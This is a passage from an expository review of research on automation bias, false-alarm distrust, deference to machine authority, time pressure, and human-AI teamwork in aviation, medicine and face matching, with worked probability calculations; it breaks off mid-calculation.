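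In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People whose system had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was the only task. This suggests that people who have to divide their attention give less of it to a system that seems to be working well.

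Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Suppose a gauge goes wrong once a month and the operator has ten other things to watch. The best schedule might be to check the gauge every few minutes, and an operator who kept to it would still miss a thirty-second failure between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Few accident reports attempt this. The objection leaves the model's account of how attention moves intact, but it does mean that people often infer "complacency" from the outcome.

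### Advice from AI systems

The early experiments used aids that did one narrow job with a fixed error rate. Many people now take advice from general-purpose AI systems, and recent experiments suggest that people make the same errors with these systems as they did with the earlier aids.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter (2025) gave 2,784 people suggestions from an AI system for an annotation task, some of them wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged than when they only had to flag them. Because the researchers varied the effort required, this is good evidence that effort affects whether people accept wrong advice. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

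Doctors can also be misled by a machine's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors trained in using AI assessed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 85%. The trial was small and didn't involve real patients, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training should have made them wary of it.

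The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged". A system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. This unevenness could make matters worse. A long run of correct alerts from a fire detector is a reasonable guide to the next one, but twenty good answers to hard questions from a jagged system may reveal little about how it will answer a twenty-first that looks easy. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, those twenty answers would still make the user less inclined to check.

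*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames automation bias for harms outside experiments, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These cases show how serious the errors can be but not how common they are, because nobody counts the times when following the machine prevented an accident.

### When most alerts are false

The opposite failure is to ignore a true alert. People often call this the "cry wolf" effect because it tends to follow a run of false alarms. It may be just as dangerous as automation bias, but it can also result from sound reasoning, since most alerts can be false when real events are rare, even if the system is accurate.

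Suppose a machine checks for a failure that is present in 1% of cases. It gives an alert in 95% of the cases with a failure, which is its hit rate, and in 5% of the cases without one, which is its false-alarm rate. Many people would guess that an alert from this machine is about 95% likely to be true. Bayes' rule gives the actual probability:

P(failure | alert) = (hit rate × failure rate) / (hit rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × rate of normal cases)

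= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99)

= 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 contain a failure, and the machine gives an alert for 95 of them. It also gives false alerts for 5% of the 9,900 normal cases, or 495. An operator therefore sees 590 alerts, of which only 95, about one in six, are true.

The same machine gives no alert in 9,410 cases, and only five of these contain a failure. An operator who understood these numbers would have high reliance and low compliance, feeling safe when the machine was silent and doubting its alerts. An observer who saw only the doubt might mistake it for prejudice against the machine.

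Whether to act on an alert that is 16% likely to be true depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With these numbers, there are 495 false alerts for every 95 true ones, or about 5.2 to one. Responding every time is worthwhile if responding to a true alert prevents more than 5.2 times the harm that a needless response causes. If it prevents less than that, ignoring the alerts is the better policy, even though the operator will sometimes ignore a real failure.

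A nurse on a busy ward may well be right not to answer a monitor alarm that usually means a loose sensor, because answering it makes another patient wait. The captain above the ridge should climb even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the warning is right, because a needless climb uses some fuel and requires a second approach, while ignoring a true warning could kill everyone on board. Her two false warnings are evidence about that ridge, but not nearly enough to make "Continue" reasonable.

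Operators can often do better by looking for a second sign of failure than by simply obeying or ignoring an alert. If a gauge reading is ten times as likely when there is a failure as when there isn't, and the gauge's errors are unrelated to the machine's, seeing that reading after the alert raises the probability of a failure from 16% to about 66%. Checking takes time, which the crew may not have.

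Designers can make alerts more believable by setting a stricter threshold, but the machine will then miss more failures. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the theory that false alarms reduce only compliance, because people stop believing alerts, and that misses reduce only reliance, because people stop trusting silence. In their study, 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

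A likely explanation is that false alarms are harder to overlook than misses. A false alarm interrupts the operator's other work and, once the operator has checked, proves the machine wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. If the result holds outside the laboratory, designers who accept many false alarms in order to catch every failure will teach operators to doubt the alerts and also to start checking while the machine is silent.

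False alerts may not lead operators to neglect true ones everywhere. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts from live air traffic control, each warning that two aircraft were coming too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses were slower at those centres. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they could ignore false alerts without ignoring true ones. The students in the laboratory also had to watch a tracking task, so checking alerts was harder for them.

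### Whether a machine holds authority

When the first officer hesitates between the captain's "Continue" and the warning system's "Pull up", only the captain has a right to his obedience, because she has legal command of the aircraft. If she tells him to turn left around a storm, he has a reason to turn left even if he would have gone right, and that reason does not depend on her being the better judge of storms. Philosophers call this practical authority. The warning gives him a reason to climb only because it is evidence that the ground is near.

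A source has another kind of authority, which philosophers call epistemic, if people have good reason to adopt its judgement about what is true. Some philosophers hold that people should let this judgement replace their own reasons rather than add it to them, because a less reliable person who adjusts a more reliable source's answers will usually make them worse. The 1999 student experiment gives this view some support, because students who always followed the aid would have done better than those who worked without it. The main objection is that people who set aside their own reasons cannot notice when the authority is wrong. This objection is especially strong for machines, because they often present wrong answers in exactly the same form as right ones.

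Rules can also give a machine's advice the force of an order. If an airline requires its pilots to follow resolution advisories, a pilot who follows one is obeying the airline.

According to Aviation Today, one cause of automation bias is that people see computers as authority figures and conform to them. The experiments with pilots and students cannot confirm this, because a student who presses the button may be obeying the aid, may think it is probably right, or may not have looked at the gauge. To isolate obedience, researchers need a situation in which people follow an instruction they would rather refuse, whether or not they think it is accurate.

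In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., 2013), a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter told people to keep renaming computer files, a task so dull that most of them tried to get out of it. After 80 minutes, 86% of those instructed by the human were still obeying, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. Each group had fewer than 15 people, but it is still striking that nearly half of the second group obeyed a machine that had no means of punishing them. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to Robot*, found no such gap when they adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority instructs people to give someone else electric shocks. About 90% followed every instruction, whether it came from a robot or a human.

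In both experiments the robot stood in for the researchers who had put it there. Participants may have been obeying the university, as a pilot who follows a resolution advisory obeys the airline. The difference between the two results could also come from the tasks, since the people renaming files had over an hour to get bored.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led people to a meeting room before smoke appeared and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 participants then went where the robot pointed instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. They trusted the robot's accuracy too much, which is easy to mistake for obedience. They wanted to get out and may have thought the robot had been programmed with a better exit, which they could believe without thinking it had any right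 to command them.

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26, between November 2022 and January 2024. "Algority" is their word for a person's tendency to give algorithms the authority they might otherwise give human experts. Participants answered questions about their trust in automation and their attitude to authority. They then considered imaginary choices, such as whether to have a human or an AI system judge a criminal case, or whether to take a friend's route or the navigation system's.

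In Milella and Cabitza's study, people who trusted automation more were more willing to let AI replace experts, to have it judge criminal cases and to follow a route it suggested. These links were all weak, and the strongest, with replacing experts, was a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. Milella and Cabitza doubt that effects of this size would be noticeable in practice. People who valued authority more were slightly less willing to be judged by AI in a criminal case (a correlation of −0.11), but respect for authority had no significant link with the other answers.

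The Italian respondents who most respected authority were not the readiest to defer to an AI judge, as they should have been if people treated a machine as a kind of superior. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Helmreich and colleagues that pilots from cultures where subordinates seldom question superiors also questioned automation less. The two findings may still be compatible. A cockpit computer comes with the airline's approval and written instructions to use it, so a pilot who respects the airline has a reason to go along with the computer. An AI judge would replace an established authority, which people who respect courts might resent.

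Survey respondents said what they would prefer in situations they had never faced, while the robot experiments recorded what people did with a machine in the room. The survey also ended before many people had taken much advice from chatbots. Its findings are therefore better evidence of who tends to trust a machine's judgement than of who would obey one. In the cockpit, the evidence for inattention and for trust in accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for obedience. If the first officer reaches for the controls when he hears "Pull up", he most likely does so because he thinks the ground is close. Acting on that belief is harder when the captain, who does have authority over him, is telling him to continue.

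## What a shortage of time does to checking and reliance

If the first officer had a minute, he could compare the map display with the radio navigation aids and ask the captain why she is so sure. He has about ten seconds, so he must skip most of these checks. The checks he skips affect how much weight he gives the machine's warning.

### How people adapt to a deadline

People who are short of time can work faster, look at less, or switch to a simpler way of deciding. The first officer might read the same instruments more quickly, read only the map, or fall back on a rule such as "when that warning sounds, climb." Working faster leads to slips. Looking at less does harm only if he skips the instrument that matters. A simple rule can work better than a rushed comparison if it suits the situation.

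Researchers who study visual search usually create time pressure by telling people to hurry or by setting a limit, according to *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior*. Either way, people tend to finish sooner and make more mistakes. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a large effect of this kind with logic puzzles, in which people chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers, though there was no penalty for overrunning. Among people who worked without advice, those with the clock took 44 seconds per puzzle and scored 51%, while those without it took 86 seconds and scored 66%.

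People may keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked on puzzles in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without time pressure. Once they had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast after it was removed. If the same happens at work, a rushed hour could affect how carefully people check things in the quiet hour that follows, though a 20-minute session of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

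What people leave out is harder to observe. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people uncover an X-ray image with a computer mouse, which recorded how much of it they saw before deciding. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, studied a simulated medical search. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people in that study who had a reliable aid searched less of the image when they had less time. They seem to have relied on the aid for part of the search.

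People can use a machine more often without adopting the simple rule of following it. In a 2009 experiment, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and changed the time requirements towards the end. The participants then used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem.

### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

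Experienced people often don't compare options at all. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their decisions, expecting to hear how they had weighed one course of action against another. Most of them said they had simply known what to do. Klein's explanation, which he called recognition-primed decision-making, runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, for example from the colour of the smoke and where it is coming from.
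2. With this recognition come expectations about what will happen next, an idea of which signs to watch, and usually one action that has worked before.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it seems likely to work, the crew does it. If not, the commander changes it or considers the next action that comes to mind.

The commander considers one option at a time and takes the first that is good enough. This is fast because the commander has learned from years of experience which options are likely to work.

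In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. Their water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out, though he could not say why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant knew what a kitchen fire should be like and noticed that this one was different, but he had not recognised it as a basement fire. Klein learned of this from an interview, and the lieutenant may have misremembered what he noticed, as some pilots did after the false fire warning.

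Recognition fails when a situation resembles a familiar one but differs in a way that matters, or when people have had plenty of experience but little chance to learn from it. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only where the signs are regular and people find out whether they were right. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working, but a passport officer who lets an impostor through may never hear of it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the same two psychologists for the warning that biases often shape even expert intuition.

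The captain above the ridge may also be recognising a situation, but she has only two earlier false warnings to judge by and little time for the third step, imagining what would happen if she were wrong.

Most experiments on time pressure and automated aids use people who are new to the task. A skilled person may recognise a pattern from experience and reach an answer before the aid gives any advice. These experiments may therefore overestimate how much time pressure increases an aid's influence on experts.

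### Why advice deserves more weight when people see less

Suppose a passport officer and a face-recognition system each judge whether a traveller is the person in the photograph. The officer is right with probability h and the system with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is:

P(system right | disagreement) = (1 − h)a / [(1 − h)a + h(1 − a)]

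If an automated system is right 92.3% of the time and an officer checking travellers is right 90% of the time, the system is right in 57% of their disagreements, so she has little reason to prefer its answer to her own. If having less time to look at each traveller reduces her accuracy to 63%, the system is right in 88% of their disagreements. She should then defer to it much more often, even though its accuracy has not changed.

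Relying more on an aid under time pressure can therefore be sensible, and researchers should not count all of it as automation bias. It is sensible only if the aid is good and people have some idea how far their own accuracy has fallen. The calculation also holds only if the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. If a blurred photograph is likely to mislead both the officer and the system, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

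### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested this with 129 members of the public in the United States. Each participant judged whether each of 78 pairs of faces showed one person or two. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told everyone that the system would be right on 92.3% of trials.

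The following table gives the main results. The figures for first answers are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Trials on which people changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

The system helped people most at the shortest viewing times. It raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points at two seconds and 12 at ten, a statistically significant difference. But final accuracy stayed below 80% at every viewing time, and people would have scored 92.3% by always copying the system.

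Most of this shortfall came from too little reliance. People's final answers were wrong on about 21% of trials, but the system was wrong on fewer than 8%. So on at least 13% of trials, people gave a wrong final answer although the system had given them the right one. Their confidence in their own answers seems to have mattered a great deal. When the system was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the trials where they had been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure. The figures were almost the same when the system was wrong.

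Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people with less time would accept more of the system's errors, but the result was not significant. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, as a proportion of the accuracy of the first answers. This pattern broadly fits their prediction, but each participant saw only two such trials at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

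An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues is another reason for caution. It was preregistered and tested a large sample with a different set of faces. The results were in the predicted direction but not significant. Hua and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy, because people did unexpectedly well without help, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. This explanation is reasonable, but the effect has so far reached significance in only one of the two experiments.

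Unlike passport officers, who can usually look again, the participants could also no longer see the faces when the system's answer appeared. They could take as long as they liked to answer. The experiment therefore measures how people weigh advice against a poor memory of two faces, not whether they skip a check that they could still make.

### Why more changes of mind need not mean more deference

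People changed their decision more often with two seconds than with ten. This could be because more of their first answers were wrong, so it doesn't show that haste made them more willing to yield.

Suppose an officer defers to the system in half of the cases where she disagrees with it. On a quiet day she disagrees about 20 travellers in 100 and changes ten decisions. On a busy day her first judgements are worse, so she disagrees about 30 in 100 and changes 15. She changes 50% more decisions on the busy day, although she is no more likely to defer when she disagrees.

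Much the same may have happened in the experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people's first answers differed from the system's on about 36% of trials at two seconds and 32% at ten. People gave way in roughly half of these disagreements at both durations. Hua and colleagues note that worse first answers gave people more opportunities to change. Their results show that people used the aid more when they had seen less, but not that they became more willing to yield in any given disagreement.

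### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested people who knew the work, which makes their experiment a useful comparison. They asked 28 people who worked in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

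Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. Participants who had been right alone were wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of the 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 of the 280 without one, or about 7% each time. Those totals include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases where the error was possible must have been higher.

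Time pressure increased the weight that people gave to the AI. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. In the 19 wrongly overturned cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

Heavier reliance can make errors larger without making them more common. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20% alone and then sees an AI estimate of 40%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, her final estimate is 29.6%, and if she gives it 0.54, her final estimate is 30.8%. Both are over the 25% line, but the second is slightly further from the correct value.

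That small shift cannot explain the whole difference, though. Two percentages are never more than 100 points apart, so an extra weight of 0.06 could add at most six points to the average error, which grew by more than eight. A few people may have relied on the AI much more than usual in these cases, or their own judgement may have been worse in a hurry. The difference could also be chance, since each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely, and the researchers did not run a significance test on them.

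The gap between the two rounds is another problem, because a pathologist who estimates 20% one day might say 30% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting both answers within the same trial.

The more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight, as one would expect from Klein's account. They may have been better at recognising what they saw, or just more confident. Either way, they would also have benefited less when the AI was right.

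### Advice before or after one's own judgement

A designer can show the machine's advice immediately or only after the person has answered. People who see the advice first may start from it and adjust too little, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A deadline could make this worse by stopping them before they have finished adjusting.

The second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 316 people, compared the two arrangements using the alien puzzles. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. When its advice was second-best or wrong, people who saw the advice before answering gave the same answer as the AI in 41% of cases without time pressure and 59% with it. When people answered before seeing the advice, the figures were 36% without time pressure and 44% with it.

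This is the clearest evidence that time pressure can lead people to accept more bad advice. But in the earlier experiment, where the same people worked with and without time pressure, the share of choices that matched poor advice rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant. Hurried habits may have carried over into the untimed work and hidden a larger effect. The measure also counts every match with poor advice, including puzzles where the person would have chosen the same medicine without it.

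Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested luggage screening with an aid that gave its advice either before or after people inspected each X-ray image. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. In the experiment where advice came first, the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. In the experiment where it came after the inspection, only people working without the aid did worse with less time. This favours asking for the person's own judgement first, although the comparison is between separate experiments and people with an aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

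Holding back the advice slows people down, however. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. People may also be reluctant to reconsider an answer they have already worked out. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements for reading X-rays, and Swaroop and colleagues cite it for the concern that experts pay less attention to advice after working to reach their own diagnosis.

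Whether it is better to see advice before or after answering may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two groups by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the group that followed it more often scored 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it first. The other group scored about the same either way and was faster when they saw the advice first. The researchers looked for this pattern after collecting the data, so it needs testing again before anyone designs a system around it.

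Forming an answer before seeing the machine's gives a person no protection when both make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2025 pathology study, examines cases where wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human opinion. Participants in the face-matching experiment said they were "definitely" sure of 34% of their first answers and 44% of their final ones, and were much more likely to gain confidence when the system agreed with them.

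The effect of time pressure also depends on when in the decision it occurs. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to give a first answer and the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. They used two tasks, spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. Limiting the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks, but people who had longer to consider the suggestion were more likely to follow it.

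The last result conflicts with the usual assumption that haste increases reliance. A likely reason is that people who have already answered need time to change their minds, so when time is short it is easiest to keep their first answer. If they have no answer yet, it may be easiest to accept the machine's. A pilot with only ten seconds to decide could therefore be more likely than one with more time to follow a surprise warning, but less likely to follow a warning that contradicts a decision already made.

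### Instant and delayed advice

Delaying an AI system's judgement by about a second might give people enough time to form their own view. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports an experiment in which 17 people watched a virtual landscape from a drone and judged whether objects on the ground were targets. The colour of an aiming mark showed the AI system's judgement, and people had 2.5 seconds to respond. In some blocks the colour appeared instantly, and in others after a delay of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds.

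When the advice was wrong, people were right 50% of the time with instant advice and 61% with delayed advice. There were only two possible answers, so people rejected the wrong instant advice about half the time. Baker and colleagues describe the response to instant advice as "blind compliance", which is too strong, because anyone who blindly followed wrong advice would have been right 0% of the time.

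The difference may not be due to timing alone. The instant system was right 78% of the time and the delayed one 90%, so they differed in accuracy as well as speed. Some people may also have responded before the delayed advice appeared, in which case it could not have misled them. The description of the method is inconsistent about workload, giving it as high throughout in one place and as alternating between low and high in another.

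The results for teams need even more care, because the teams were simulated. Baker and colleagues took the answers of people who had worked alone and combined them by computer into every possible group of two, four, six or eight. When the advice was wrong, simulated groups of eight were right 74% of the time with instant advice and 100% with delayed advice. They suggest, plausibly, that if instant advice leads everyone to make the same mistake, combining their answers cannot correct it. But the 11.7 million simulated decisions come from 17 people, none of whom could question a colleague, persuade one or keep quiet because of rank. The simulation therefore can't show how a real crew would respond.

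### More use, more accepted errors and worse outcomes

The claim that time pressure makes people "over-rely" on an automated aid can mean that they use it more, accept more of its errors, or get worse results. Each meaning needs separate evidence, because each can be true without the next.

The best-supported finding is that people use automated aids more when time is short. The missile planners in the 2009 study called on their aid more often. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, people changed more decisions in the face-matching task, and pathologists gave more weight to the AI. Cao and colleagues found an important exception when time ran short after the advice had appeared.

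There is less support for the claim that people accept more errors. Swaroop and colleagues found a clear increase in their second experiment but not in their first. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase, and the pathologists showed no change in how often they accepted errors. The last two experiments recorded few errors, so they are only weak evidence against an increase. For now, it is reasonable to expect some increase when people receive advice before forming a view, but not to assume one in every setting.

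In Swaroop's second experiment, people who saw the advice first accepted more bad recommendations when they were under time pressure, and they scored 74%, compared with 77% for those who weren't hurried. They still did far better than people under the same time pressure who had no advice, who scored 51%.

Haste can even improve results if it stops people from rejecting good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. The luggage-screening experiments showed no such improvement, so the benefit is not consistent. If the machine is less accurate than a hurried person, following it more will usually make the results worse.

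All these scores count every mistake equally. A 3-point fall in accuracy may be acceptable for finishing a puzzle 35 seconds sooner, but it would matter much more if the additional mistakes included shutting down a healthy engine.

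## Crews that include a machine, and conflicting instructions

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In the experiments on automated aids, most people who followed bad advice were working alone, and a second person might have stopped them. But two pilots usually watch the same displays and hear the same alerts, so the same error may mislead both.

### A second pair of eyes

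*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, the same 144 students whose training Skitka varied. They did the same tracking and monitoring task as in her earlier experiment, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers randomly picked one student in each pair as the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other, as copilot, helped watch the gauges and map while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real copilot's navigation and radio work.

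Students who worked in pairs did not differ significantly from those who worked alone on either type of error. Overall, the students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Skitka notes in her NASA report that people often try harder when somebody else is present, but also tend to make less effort when they share a task. The two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have been strong enough to matter.

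Students missed an average of 1.85 of the events the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), so a pair would make roughly 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an improvement that big, but it could easily have missed a reduction of half an error.

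The students' lapses were probably related because both members of a pair depended on the same aid. When it was silent, nothing prompted either student to look at the gauges. Similarly, in the 2026 simulation by Baker and colleagues, combining people's answers corrected fewer errors when everyone had instantly seen the same wrong advice.

The copilots also could not press the buttons, so they had to tell the pilot about anything they noticed. Skitka's report does not separate events a copilot never saw from those a copilot saw but failed to mention in time. Neither student had any rank beyond a role assigned a few minutes earlier. The experiment therefore tests whether a second person helps, but not what happens when that person is afraid to correct a superior.

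Mosier, Skitka and two other researchers published a companion study in 2001 of professional airline crews in a NASA simulator. The crews made the same kinds of error that single pilots had made in earlier work, and some crew members again remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. Training about automation bias had reduced the students' commission errors, but it made no difference to the pilots. No pilots flew alone in this study, so crews and single pilots can only be compared across separate experiments, and the direct evidence that a second person adds little comes from the students.

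### Citing the machine to question a colleague

A machine that can mislead two people at once might also help one of them disagree with the other. A nurse who doubts a consultant's diagnosis may find it easier to point to a reading on a screen than to say the consultant is wrong. She would still be using safety voice, but she would risk less if she turned out to be wrong.

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Teaming*, looked for this effect among 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four, each of which had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition. The three scenarios were a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, a collapsed lung after multiple injuries, and septic shock.

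The "AI agent" was a ventilator that continuously adapted its breathing support to the patient's data, a job that doctors and nurses used to do. Every participant had worked with it for at least six months. It could not hold a conversation, so staff consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data. If the data contradicted the team's diagnosis, someone on the team had to notice and tell the others.

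An observer coded 9,850 events from video recordings into five kinds: consulting the ventilator, consulting a colleague, using other equipment, proposing a diagnosis, and speaking up. Speaking up meant doubting or contradicting aloud what a colleague said or did. Bienefeld and colleagues split the teams at the median clinical performance score and examined which behaviour directly followed which.

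The averages they report imply that speaking up made up about 7% of all events. If it also made up about 7% of the events directly after someone consulted the ventilator, the two behaviours would be unrelated. A much higher share would suggest a link. The table below gives the results as z-values, which measure how far the frequency of each sequence departed from chance. A value above 1.96 means that the second behaviour followed the first significantly more often than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means significantly less often.

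| First behaviour | Next behaviour | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Proposing a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting a colleague | Proposing a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

People in the better teams spoke up unusually often just after someone consulted the ventilator, but in the weaker teams this link was not statistically significant. After someone consulted a colleague, people in both groups were less likely to speak up, although the result for the weaker teams fell just short of significance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable voicing a doubt that comes from a machine.

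That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test whether the ventilator helped juniors question seniors. The researchers did not break the results down by rank, so a consultant contradicting a nurse counted the same as the reverse. The whole effect could have come from senior doctors reading the screen and correcting everyone else.

The negative link between consulting a colleague and then voicing a doubt may also have a simpler explanation than fear. Someone who asks "Did the patient have a slow heartbeat when you got here?" has to wait for an answer and may then ask another question. Someone who reads a screen doesn't need to ask anyone, so their next remark can be an objection. Because the analysis counted only the next event, it would miss a doubt raised two questions later.

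Good teams consulted the ventilator slightly less often than weaker teams (about 16 times in 20 minutes, compared with 19) and spoke up slightly more often (5.7 times, compared with 4.7), but neither difference was significant. A team that understands ventilator data well will probably time its objections better and also treat the patient better, even if the machine does not make objecting less frightening. Because the study was observational, it cannot separate the effect of understanding the data from any effect the machine had on willingness to object.

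The scenarios could also have contributed to the pattern. A collapsed lung affects breathing directly, so it may give people more reason to cite a ventilator than a heart attack does. If teams also tended to score higher on that case, the better teams would appear to make more use of the machine when speaking up. Dividing the teams at the median is another problem, because a team one point above it counted as high-performing, like the very best. The strength of the result also depends on treating the events as independent, although they came from only 45 teams.

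Even if the effect is real, it could have a drawback. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people might "hide behind the technology" and stop voicing their own doubts. A nurse may think a patient looks worse than he did an hour ago without being able to point to any number. If her colleagues become used to objections backed by a reading, she may find it harder to raise her concern.

More recent work on "human-AI teams" does not necessarily help with questions about rank, because a team in this literature can be one person and one machine. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies published between 2007 and 2024 and deliberately included studies of such pairs. They found that researchers had paid much less attention to how teams form and change over the long term than to how teams divide tasks and coordinate. That gap matters here because a junior's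 willingness to speak up often depends on how a senior reacted last time.

### When the senior cites the machine

A machine could also make a senior colleague harder to question. If the consultant says "The system agrees with me," a nurse who disagrees has to contradict them both. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, lists five sources of authority that theorists commonly recognise: formal position, expertise, personal relationships, the power to coerce and the power to reward. He argues that people defer to AI systems mainly because of their apparent expertise. On this view, a consultant who cites the system adds its apparent expertise to the authority of her position.

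Hawkins also thinks the people who work with such a system rarely know enough to check its output. If so, when a senior says "The system agrees with me," a junior who would otherwise have objected may have no answer and stay silent, even if the senior understands the output no better. His essay offers an argument but no data.

The junior should still ask whether the senior reached the same view independently. Suppose a consultant is right 80% of the time on some yes-or-no question and a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. Before hearing from either, the nurse thinks both answers equally likely. If the consultant and the system then give the same answer independently, the probability that it is correct is:

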